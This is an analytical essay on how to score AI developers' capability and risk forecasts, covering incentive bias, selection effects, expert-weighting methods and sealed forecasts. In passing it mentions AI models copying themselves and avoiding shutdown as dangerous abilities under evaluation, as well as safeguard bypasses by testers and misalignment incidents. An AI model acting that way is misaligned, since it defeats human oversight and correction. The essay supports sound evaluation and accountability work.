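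One test of a developer's judgment is whether an observer could have predicted the direction of its revisions. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now, so upward and downward revisions, weighted by size, should balance out in the long run. A developer that keeps finding its models more capable than it expected is probably not learning enough from each surprise. Most of the groups in Todd's 2026 comparison had this problem, and Cotra's admission of it has the word "again" in its title.

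Outsiders can also check whether a developer's risk claims change along with its capability forecasts. If a developer said in January that a dangerous ability was years away, then found it in a model in June, it should normally raise its risk estimate or explain which safeguard offset the added risk. Outsiders can make this check without waiting for a catastrophe, as long as the developer stated both its forecast and its risk estimate clearly.

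### Why they cannot settle disagreements about risk

The argument against relying on capability forecasts is that people with very different views of the danger often make similar ones. If two people give the same probability to an event, its outcome is no evidence about whose view of the danger is right, however many such events there are. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants in the XPT forecasting tournament agreed much more about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

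Karger and colleagues suggest that people may look more for evidence that confirms their views when events are less likely to prove them wrong soon. If so, a forecaster might be careful about predicting next year's test scores because somebody will check the prediction, but much less careful about predicting a disaster that may never happen. A good score on short-run forecasts would then not show that the forecaster takes the same care with long-run risks.

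In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. They spent eight weeks on the project. At the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. (The institute counted both extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation.)

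The sceptics and the worried participants hardly disagreed about whether AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for those systems to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities. Accurate forecasts of test scores could help answer that last question but are little use for the others.

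The institute asked the participants to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about progress in many ordinary AI capabilities were less useful. The participants could not simply add up the effects of several such questions, because if one of these events happens, the others are more likely to happen too.

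Even waiting until 2100 might not settle the matter. If no catastrophe happens, an observer who began with even odds should favour the sceptics by 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1, which is 56% confidence in the sceptics. A catastrophe would favour the worried group by more than 160 to 1, but it might leave nobody alive to score the forecasts.

The tournament's next large set of answers will come in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, that will favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a further factor of nine. The institute leaves open how much a group that is right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

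A developer's past capability forecasts deserve more weight in judging a release decision next month than in judging risk over the rest of the century, because the release decision depends heavily on what the next model can do. But they should count more against a developer than for it. If a company has often failed to foresee what its models could do, outsiders should distrust its assurance that the next one is too weak to be dangerous. A good record makes that assurance more credible, but it is almost no evidence that a model strong enough to be dangerous would behave safely or that the safeguards would hold.

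## How do self-interest and selection distort the record?

A company's past predictions are good evidence of its judgment only if they reflect what the company believed and are a fair sample of what it predicted. Developers benefit when people believe them, so they may slant what they say. The sample may also be skewed, because outsiders see only the predictions that a developer chose to publish and that somebody later chose to grade.

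### What developers gain from their predictions

A bold capability forecast helps a developer raise money and hire staff. An investor who expects AI to do most office work within two years will pay more for a share of the company than one who expects that to take twenty years.

A developer's warning can also advertise its model, because a model that can break into well-defended computers is probably also very good at ordinary programming. Warnings can also encourage governments to pass rules that are harder on smaller rivals. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would lose all of it. A reassurance lets the developer release and sell its model.

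If these motives determined what developers said, each would produce its own pattern of errors.

| Statement | What the developer gains | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Bold capability forecast | Money and staff | Dates that are too early, especially when the company is raising money |
| Warning about its own model | Publicity | Exaggerated claims about what the model can do |
| Warning about AI in general | Rules that burden rivals | More alarm about other companies' models than about its own |
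| Reassurance | Permission to release | Risk ratings that are too low and rise only after release |

The record only partly fits this pattern. Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code, Musk's about AI smarter than any person and Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce were all too early. But sincere enthusiasts would make the same mistake, and people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to start AI companies. Developers have also been too cautious. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, according to jessicata's yearly collection of predictions on the forum LessWrong. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem. If OpenAI exaggerated whenever it could, it would probably have predicted more.

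The evidence on warnings is mixed too. OpenAI overestimated how soon people would misuse GPT-2. Critics called Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview hype, but outside tests largely confirmed its claims about the model's skill at exploiting flaws. As for reassurances, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating only after serious incidents, when many of the models were already on sale. But a company that cared only about sales would have kept quiet about the incidents and the new rating.

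Anthropic has also emphasised different facts to different audiences. Amodei told another chief executive that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code, while the Mythos Preview system card stressed that AI was far from doubling the pace of the company's research. Both statements can be true, but the first impresses customers and the second keeps the company below its own threshold for concern.

A better test of self-interest is whether a developer's errors grow when it has more to gain from them. A developer who is just too optimistic should be about equally wrong all year, while one who exaggerates to raise money should be more wrong just before a funding round. This test needs more forecasts than anyone has collected. If a developer were too early on 8 of 10 forecasts made while raising money and on 5 of 10 made at other times, a gap at least that large would occur about 17% of the time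 even if fundraising had no effect.

### Can a self-serving statement be true?

Self-interest is a reason to give a statement less weight, but it doesn't show that the statement is false. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work. Developers' defenders can make the same point about AI.

Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A company with nothing to gain would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so its warning should raise the observer's probability of danger from 50% to 90%. A company that wants publicity would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, so its warning should raise the probability only from 50% to 60%. Critics go too far when they treat a company's interest in a warning as proof that the danger is invented.

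Some warnings also cost the company sales. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its launch, and the filters on Fable 5 block many harmless requests from paying customers. If the prospect of losing sales led a company to warn about only 5% of its safe models, a warning would raise the observer's probability that the model is dangerous to about 95%.

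An observer judging a costly warning has to subtract the benefits from the cost. If holding back a model loses a developer $500 million in sales but brings it $1 billion worth of publicity and investment, the developer has gained overall. Outsiders can't easily estimate either figure, so a costly warning deserves more trust than a free one, but less than its cost alone would justify.

### What company earnings forecasts show

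AI developers have made too few forecasts for anyone to measure the effect of their motives well. Listed companies have made thousands of forecasts about their own profits, and investors can check each one against an audited report.

Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, examined whether managers bias their profit forecasts when they have a reason to. The researchers expected the answer to depend on how easily investors could detect the bias. A forecast that is far off looks suspicious if a company's profits are stable, but it may look like an honest mistake if profits are hard to predict.

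The study found two opposite biases in company forecasts where bias was difficult to detect. Companies in financial trouble were more optimistic than healthy ones, perhaps because their managers wanted to keep their jobs. Companies in industries with few competitors were more pessimistic than those in crowded industries, and this pessimism could discourage new rivals from entering.

Earlier research often found that forecasts were unbiased on average, but opposite biases can cancel out in an average. If half of all companies forecast 5% too high and the other half 5% too low, the average error is zero. Similarly, an AI developer could overstate what its next model will do, understate the risk, and still look unbiased in a score that combines the two.

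When a forecast was better than analysts had expected, investors immediately priced in its likely bias. When it was worse, they at first took it at face value, although its bias was also predictable, and share prices adjusted only later. Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton that managers are just as likely to manipulate bad news as good news. Similarly, an AI developer's warning can be biased even when it sounds like an admission.

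In *Prior forecasting accuracy and investor reaction to management earnings forecasts*, Hutton and Stocken (2021) examine whether investors also take account of a company's past accuracy. Related studies suggest that analysts and investors do. Rogers and Stocken cite Williams, who found that analysts' responses to a company's new forecast depended on how useful its previous ones had been. In *Management forecast credibility and underreaction to news*, Ng, Tuna and Verdi (2014) found that investors respond too little to forecasts in general, but that more credible forecasts produce a larger immediate change in share prices.

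Independent analysts also have conflicts of interest. They may want to win investment-banking business for their employer, generate trading commissions or stay on good terms with the companies that give them information. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, a 2013 survey of this research by Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, reports Hong and Kubik's finding that optimistic analysts had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. Investors know about these conflicts, yet *Crowdsourced Forecasts and the Market Reaction* cites several studies showing that they don't fully correct for the resulting bias. Outside evaluators of AI companies also depend on access to information, although METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that evaluators with access can still be critical.

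### When forecasters care about their reputation

Forecasters may distort their predictions even if they have no product to sell and want only to look accurate. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model how this happens.

Suppose everyone expects AI to gain some ability in ten years, but one forecaster has private research that points to two years and is as reliable as the public view. That forecaster's honest forecast is the average, six years.

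If the audience believes the forecaster is honest, it can infer the research result behind a forecast. A forecast of six years implies that the research pointed to two. If the ability then arrives after about six years, as the forecaster expects, the research will look four years off. A forecast of eight years would imply that the research pointed to six, which would look very accurate. A forecaster who wants to seem well informed therefore says eight, which is closer to what everybody already thinks.

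Competition has the opposite effect. If most of the attention goes to whoever comes closest, a forecaster gains by being right when few others are. This gives forecasters a reason to depart from the prevailing view, even if doing so makes their forecasts somewhat less accurate.

In the model, every forecast is a weighted average of the private research and the public view. The research has precision τ and the public view has precision ν, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

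| Aim | Weight on private research | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | τ/(τ + ν) | 6 years |
| Looking well informed to a trusting audience | (τ/(τ + ν))² | 8 years |
| Winning a contest | (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/2ν | About 5 years |

A more suspicious audience would expect forecasters to shift their numbers towards the public view and stop taking precise numbers at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a forecaster who cares only about reputation can then make only vague claims credibly, such as "sooner than people think".

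Real forecasters have both motives. Marinovic and colleagues estimated the relative strength of the two from economists' yearly predictions of US economic growth in Business Week. The economists gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, twice the 0.13 that honest forecasts would have given it, so competition seemed to be the stronger motive. However, overconfidence would produce the same result, and the anonymous forecasts in another survey were even more spread out.

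The model plausibly describes how AI companies speak. Chief executives compete for attention in interviews and give bold dates, while system cards describe risks as "low" or as something the company "cannot rule out". Simpler explanations, such as cautious lawyers and real uncertainty, could also explain the vague wording, so it is weak evidence that reputation is the cause.

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of the reputational model by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected honesty. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where many outcomes are very uncertain. But the evaluators in the experiment could always compare the report with what happened.

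### Where the comparison with AI fails

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model, forecasters can't affect the outcome, everyone later observes it, and forecasters don't care what people decide after hearing the forecast. None of these assumptions holds for a developer that estimates the risk of its own AI model.

The most important difference between AI risk forecasts and profit forecasts is that no audit can establish how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe that didn't happen. An audited report shows within months how far off a profit forecast was, and a manager who knowingly misled investors can face prosecution. Traders also mark down the shares of companies they have caught misleading investors, which they call a "liar's discount".

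When nobody sees the outcome, it is unclear from theory which way forecasts will lean. Marinovic and colleagues point out that forecasters who care only about their reputation would then repeat the accepted view. But in a model by Prendergast and Stole, managers who know how good their information is exaggerate to show it off. A developer's estimate of catastrophic risk could therefore be distorted in either direction, and no later event would correct it.

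Expertise is not a remedy either. When Marinovic and colleagues add a reward for optimism to their model, better-informed forecasters become more biased. In studies of real analysts, however, concern for personal reputation seems to restrain them, and they are less biased when more of them cover the same company. This restraint is probably weaker in AI, because only a few companies can build the most capable models and each knows far more about its own models than any competitor does.

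### Forecasts that are also goals

A developer can make some of its predictions come true. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for the company's work on coding agents. Meta could make this more likely by telling its engineers to use AI more.

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of reaching a target with its normal efforts and an 80% chance if it makes the target a priority. It prioritizes the target, forecasts 80% and succeeds, for a Brier score of 0.04. An outsider who understood the technology equally well but didn't know about the plan would have forecast 40% and scored 0.36. The company scored better because it knew its own plans, not because it understood AI better. This is the opposite of the prevented-harm problem, which makes a good warning look wrong.

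An evaluator can partly correct for this by giving more weight to forecasts about things the developer doesn't control, such as when a rival will match its model or how quickly criminals will adopt a new ability. Anthropic's prediction about when rivals would have Mythos-class models is a better test in this respect than OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern.

Developers also hold much of the data needed to check their forecasts. Anthropic could have settled the argument about its own code by publishing the share AI wrote each month from the start, but outsiders had to estimate it. When OpenAI made its 2025 forecast about scientific discoveries, it cited its own research progress, most of which outsiders could not see. Inside knowledge is a good reason to listen to a company's forecasts, but it also lets the company choose how to measure the outcome and announce results when they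 look good.

### Who chooses the predictions?

Selection starts inside the company, when it decides which forecasts to make public. Suppose an employee with no skill makes ten private forecasts, each with a 50% chance of coming true. At least three will come true about 95% of the time, and the company can announce only three of the correct ones. The public record would then show three successes out of three, which would be almost no evidence of skill.

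People who compile forecasts have the opposite tendency, because bold claims are more interesting to grade. Suppose a chief executive makes 80 moderate forecasts, of which 70% come true, and 20 bold ones, of which 20% come true. The overall success rate is 60%, but someone who collects only the bold forecasts will report 20%.

That happens to be the success rate for the five settled forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger's list of loud predictions. Only three of the five came from heads of AI companies (Altman, Amodei and Musk), and all three missed. Three forecasts are too few to judge leaders in general. Even if leaders' bold forecasts came true 40% of the time, three in a row would miss about 22% of the time.

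Todd, by contrast, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The findings differ because of the sample and the grading rule. Todd compared leaders' forecasts of test scores, revenue and similar measures with those of other groups. The Ledger scores whether an event happened by the deadline, while Todd measures how far the forecast was from what happened.

Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. jessicata's collection marks this prediction as false, though AI solved one about eight months after the deadline. The median AI researcher in the survey Todd cites was too late by nearly 28 years. A list of bold claims graded at their deadlines would include McLau's miss but omit the much larger error in the survey.

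So leaders can miss most of their deadlines and still be closer to the truth than most other people. The Ledger's rule is more useful for judging a promise about next year, and Todd's for deciding when safeguards have to be ready, because preparing eight months too early does much less harm than preparing decades too late.

Compilers also decide what each prediction means. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger marks this as missed because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against Hinton's advice, but it doesn't show whether AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans.

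Partial credit can change a score even when the sample stays the same. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count for half. For the ten predictions it made in 2025, the rates are 20% and 45%. The report gives a reason for every verdict, so readers can disagree. It also deliberately predicts unlikely events, because it could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

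Eight of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded overestimated AI progress. The collection includes a caveat that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

The best-known argument about selecting predictions concerned Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. By 2022, he thought it almost certainly would. He doesn't run an AI company, but many people concerned about AI gave his estimate a lot of weight.

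In June 2022, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should trust Yudkowsky's estimates no more than those of other smart people who had thought about AI for a long time. Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence or a failure to learn from it. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans, in around 2008 or 2010. In 2008, he expected a small group with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough, whereas later progress took huge amounts of computing power and data.

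Garfinkel acknowledged that his examples were cherry-picked and that Yudkowsky would look better in a full review. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

This defence is reasonable if the aim is to show that the record is not spotless, but Garfinkel's examples don't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. Somebody who makes 60 predictions, 80% of them good, still has 12 bad ones, twice as many as Garfinkel listed. Garfinkel later explained that he had used the examples that came to mind first. He had originally meant them to represent the main belief behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised he couldn't defend that claim. He also conceded that he had not adequately supported his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky.

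Another dispute was about whether the prediction was relevant. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, and one critic compared the prediction to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that few students start an organisation and devote years of work to such a belief, and that the old prediction closely resembled the new one, since Yudkowsky expected both times that a new technology would soon kill everyone. The resemblance makes the example more relevant than its age suggests, but a single forecast from more than 20 years earlier is still weak evidence of a person's current judgment.

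Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to the whole method. He wrote that for people who do pioneering work, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with clean records have never made a big claim. Lists of mistakes therefore favour people who say little or repeat what others think. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still give Yudkowsky's general view of AI a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills.

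Rohin Shah, also an AI researcher, explained why the probabilities matter: if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would do the same helps in only one case in 10,000, but if the chance is 50%, it helps in half of cases. Somebody dividing money between the two problems needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, regardless of how original the person who proposed it is. A developer deciding whether to release a model is in a similar position, so Garfinkel's distinction matters more for judging companies than Ngo's objection. But Ngo is right that a company that never predicts anything will have no recorded mistakes.

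The one successful forecast on AI Forecast Ledger is Yudkowsky's. He bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Yudkowsky therefore looks like the best forecaster on the Ledger, but a reader who saw only Garfinkel's list would think him a poor one. The success is also ambiguous, because the bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought the event more likely than Christiano did, not that he expected it to happen.

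## What would developers have to publish to be scored fairly?

To be scored fairly, a developer would have to publish forecasts that state an event, a date and a probability, so that nobody has to interpret them afterwards. Developers' risk claims usually lack all three. Yudkowsky's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad was easy to grade because it named an event and a date, though it gave no probability.

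### Rewriting a risk statement

A typical system card might say, "With our safeguards in place, we believe the risk of serious cyber misuse is low." This invented sentence doesn't define "serious" or "low", covers no particular period, and leaves the company to decide whether it was right. Real risk claims have the same gaps. If the company released the model on 1 February 2027, it could publish these forecasts instead. The probabilities and judges are only examples.

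| Question | Probability | Deadline | Evidence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the company releases the model with safeguards, will someone use it in an attack that causes at least $100 million of damage? | 2% | 31 January 2028 | Incident reports, court records | UK AI Security Institute |
| If the company releases it without safeguards, will the same thing happen? | 10% | 31 January 2028 | Incident reports, court records | UK AI Security Institute |
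| Will outside testers get past the safeguards and obtain a working attack on a current web browser? | 40% | 30 April 2027 | Testers' reports | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Will at least ten users attack real organisations with the model? | 30% | 31 January 2028 | The company's monitoring records | METR |
| Will the model break into a simulated network with active defenders in at least half of its attempts? | 20% | 30 April 2027 | Published test results | Epoch AI |

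Suppose the company releases the model with safeguards and no attack causes $100 million of damage, but the testers get past the safeguards, more than ten users attack real organisations, and the model usually fails against active defenders. The Brier scores for the four questions that resolve are 0.0004, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.04. Their average is 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 the company would get by answering 50% every time.

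The company's original sentence covered only the damage, and it was right about that. But it underestimated how easily people could get past its safeguards and how many would try to misuse the model. Both mistakes are reasons to doubt the company the next time it calls a risk "low". Readers would learn little from the damage forecast alone, because it takes dozens of releases to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

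The judge will sometimes be unsure whether the attacker used the model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and note that public databases of software flaws typically don't record what AI contributed to an attack. A judge could handle this by giving a probability r that the event happened as described. The score for a forecast of q is then

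r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q².

If the judge is 60% sure that the attacker used the model, a 2% forecast scores 0.58. Marking the question as unresolved would spare the company that penalty. But attackers usually hide their methods, so doing this would leave many of the most important questions ungraded.

A company's lawyers may object to publishing such a table. If a $100 million attack happened, the victims could cite the 2% as proof that the company had known about the danger, so the vague sentence is safer in court. Participants in the workshop suggested safe-harbour rules, which would protect companies that disclose risks in good faith. Such a rule could stop victims from using the forecast as evidence while leaving the company liable for the harm. A broader rule could let a company escape liability for a disaster by predicting it.

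### Who should choose the questions?

A developer that writes its own questions can improve its score by choosing easy ones, but comparing that score with outside forecasters' score on the same questions removes most of the advantage. A skill score is 1 − B/B₀, where B is the developer's Brier score and B₀ is the outsiders'. If both gave 99% to an easy event, the skill score is zero. If the developer gave an event 60%, outsiders gave it 40%, and it happened, the skill score is 1 − 0.16/0.36, or 0.56.

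The developer could still pick questions about its own plans, where it has an advantage over outsiders. An outside body could make the scoring fairer by writing one list of questions and asking every developer to answer all of them. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes assessing the questions as well as the answers, including how informative each question is about the larger issue. A question about whether users attacked real organisations would rate well by that standard, unlike one about next year's sales.

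### Harm with and without safeguards

The two damage forecasts in the table, 2% with safeguards and 10% without, imply that the safeguards remove four fifths of the risk, but only if both forecasts are about the same model in the same circumstances.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with an example about COVID-19. A government is more likely to require masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might therefore still predict more deaths with a mask requirement than without one.

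AI developers would run into the same problem. Suppose a company adds safeguards only to models that look dangerous in tests. Its dangerous models have a 20% risk of causing serious harm without safeguards and 4% with them, while its milder models have a 1% risk without safeguards. The models released with safeguards would then have a 4% risk and those released without them a 1% risk, so the safeguards would seem to quadruple the risk. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. A developer should likewise forecast what would happen if it released a specific model today, first with the safeguards and then without them.

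Only one of those forecasts can resolve. Removing the safeguards a year after the release would not settle the other, because defenders and attackers would have changed by then. If the company cancels the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, neither forecast resolves. A developer can therefore exaggerate the danger of the option it rejects without affecting its score.

Evaluators can still check the assumptions behind the untested forecast. The company might have reached its 10% by assuming 20 serious attackers in a year, each with a 0.5% chance of causing $100 million of damage if no filters stopped them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%. Blocked requests provide evidence about the number of attackers, and a controlled trial in which some participants use the model without filters provides evidence about how much it helps them. Jackson and colleagues recommend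 this kind of partial check and also want modellers to keep a list of their assumptions with the evidence for each. If such a list were public, outsiders could see which assumptions had failed without waiting for a disaster.

### Weighting forecasters by their answers to test questions

Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can validate a model of catastrophic risk without outcomes to compare it with, but the model's purpose is to help prevent those outcomes. Other fields with the same difficulty, such as nuclear safety and volcano monitoring, have used the classical model, a method the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s.

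Experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, middle and high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. If these probabilities are accurate, out of 20 true answers, about one should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

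Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the formulas. The calibration score C is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by luck:

C = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)).

Here N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four ranges, pᵢ is the share that should have, and χ² is a chi-square variable, with three degrees of freedom in this case. The informativeness score I is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is

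w = C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise,

where α is a cut-off, often 0.05. The weights are then rescaled so that they add up to 1.

Here is an example with two experts and 20 questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each range, from lowest to highest | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Informativeness | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Calibration × informativeness | 0.83 | 0.012 |

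Expert B gave ranges about half as wide as A's, but eight of the 20 true answers fell outside them, when only two should have. A gets about 99% of the weight without a cut-off and all of it with a cut-off of 0.05. If A puts the chance that AI-assisted attacks will hit more than 100 hospitals next year at 10% and B puts it at 1%, the weighted forecast is about 10%. A simple average would be 5.5%.

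Most studies use about ten test questions, which Cooke says can reveal only large differences. If B had answered ten questions with the same proportions of hits and misses, B's calibration score would have been 0.10, and B would have passed the cut-off.

The evidence that experts need such testing is strong. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three quarters of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) similarly found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

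The differences between experts also weren't just luck. For each of the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three studies. It was in the top 5% in 20.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether the weights improve predictions by setting them with about 80% of the test questions in each study and trying them on the rest. The weighted combination had a better overall score than an equal-weight combination in 42 of the 49 studies because its ranges were narrower. It was slightly less well calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54.

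The weights also reduced errors in single-number predictions, but by less than the headline result suggests. Averaging the experts' middle values gave an error 1.65 times that of the weighted method. Most of that improvement came from combining the experts' full ranges, because doing so with equal weights gave an error only about 13% larger than the weighted method's. The comparison also set and tested the weights on the same questions, which favours the weighted method.

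For AI developers, the main doubt is whether forecasters who score well on test questions also judge catastrophes well. Colson and Cooke acknowledge in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that true out-of-sample tests are rarely possible, because the quantities that matter are seldom observed in time. Researchers can show that the weights given to experts predict the answers to more test questions, but this doesn't establish that they predict those quantities. The method would be most useful for excluding forecasters who are badly overconfident about ordinary AI incidents, since there is little reason to trust their 0.1% estimate for a disaster.

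### Scoring forecasters on one another's predictions

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need outcomes. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Everyone expects the other group to look for the truth, so the best strategy should be to look for it too.

Karger and colleagues tested this in June 2021 with 1,284 people who predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. They offered $100 to the most accurate forecasters in one group and to those in a second group whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. People in a third group had a random chance of winning $100.

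On the main measure, the people predicting the superforecasters' forecasts did as well as those predicting the outcomes. The two groups' median scores were 0.52 and 0.53 standard deviations better than the third group's average, while the third group's median was only 0.34 better than that average. On a second measure, which accounted for the forecasters' whole ranges, the people predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than those predicting the outcomes but still clearly better than the third group.

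The experiment shows that people will make an effort to predict other forecasters' answers when they can't expect to be graded on events. But those answers may be wrong, as a second study illustrates. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of experienced forecasters to predict US deaths from COVID-19 and how much 13 policies would reduce them. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021.

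If the other team's median was also 280,000, a forecaster who correctly said 379,000 would have lost much of the prize, and one who repeated the common mistake would have won it. Reciprocal scoring does not penalize errors that everyone shares. This is a serious weakness when forecasting AI risk, where forecasters often know one another and read the same reports.

Someone with private information also gains by ignoring it if the other group doesn't have it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone in the other group will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This works for an obscure article, but outsiders can't find a developer's secret test results by searching, so both groups would need access to the same confidential evidence. Even then, the forecasters might not be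 fully honest. Of the 19 participants who completed a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven admitted to sometimes reporting something other than their true belief.

### Sealed forecasts

Some forecasts could be dangerous to publish. If a company announced that its model had an 80% chance of helping a beginner with a particular step in making a virus, it would be telling attackers which step to try. The company could instead give the forecast to an outside body, which would keep it confidential and open it on a fixed date.

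Anthropic did something similar when it published hashes of its descriptions of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. A hash is less secure for a forecast, because anyone could hash every whole percentage from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. The company would have to add a long random string to the forecast before hashing it.

Hashes alone also don't stop a company from hiding its failures. It could seal forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% for the same event and later reveal only the most accurate one. The outside body would have to number every forecast, accept only one per question, and open them all on schedule, even if the company objected. OpenAI's registered predictions for GPT-4 would have been much stronger evidence if an outside body had kept them this way.

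Sealing also reduces the prevented-harm problem, because the public and other companies can't take precautions in response to a warning they haven't seen. It doesn't eliminate the problem, because the company may still act on its own forecast. Sealed forecasts may also be more honest, since investors can't react to them, although a court might order the outside body to open them early.

Nobody can use a sealed forecast to decide whether to trust a release now. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured a compromise in which the public sees the general conclusions and trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details. For example, a company could publish its estimate of the overall probability of serious harm from biological misuse and seal its forecasts about particular laboratory steps.

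### Who would decide what happened?

Outsiders can't tell how many users attacked real organisations with a model, but evaluators who work inside the company might be able to. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

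The evaluators' right to publish matters as much as their access. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's earlier review of its misalignment claims. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that under the new arrangement Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to redact sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

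In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI had already supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Such tests can resolve questions about capability, but answering questions about misuse requires access after launch.

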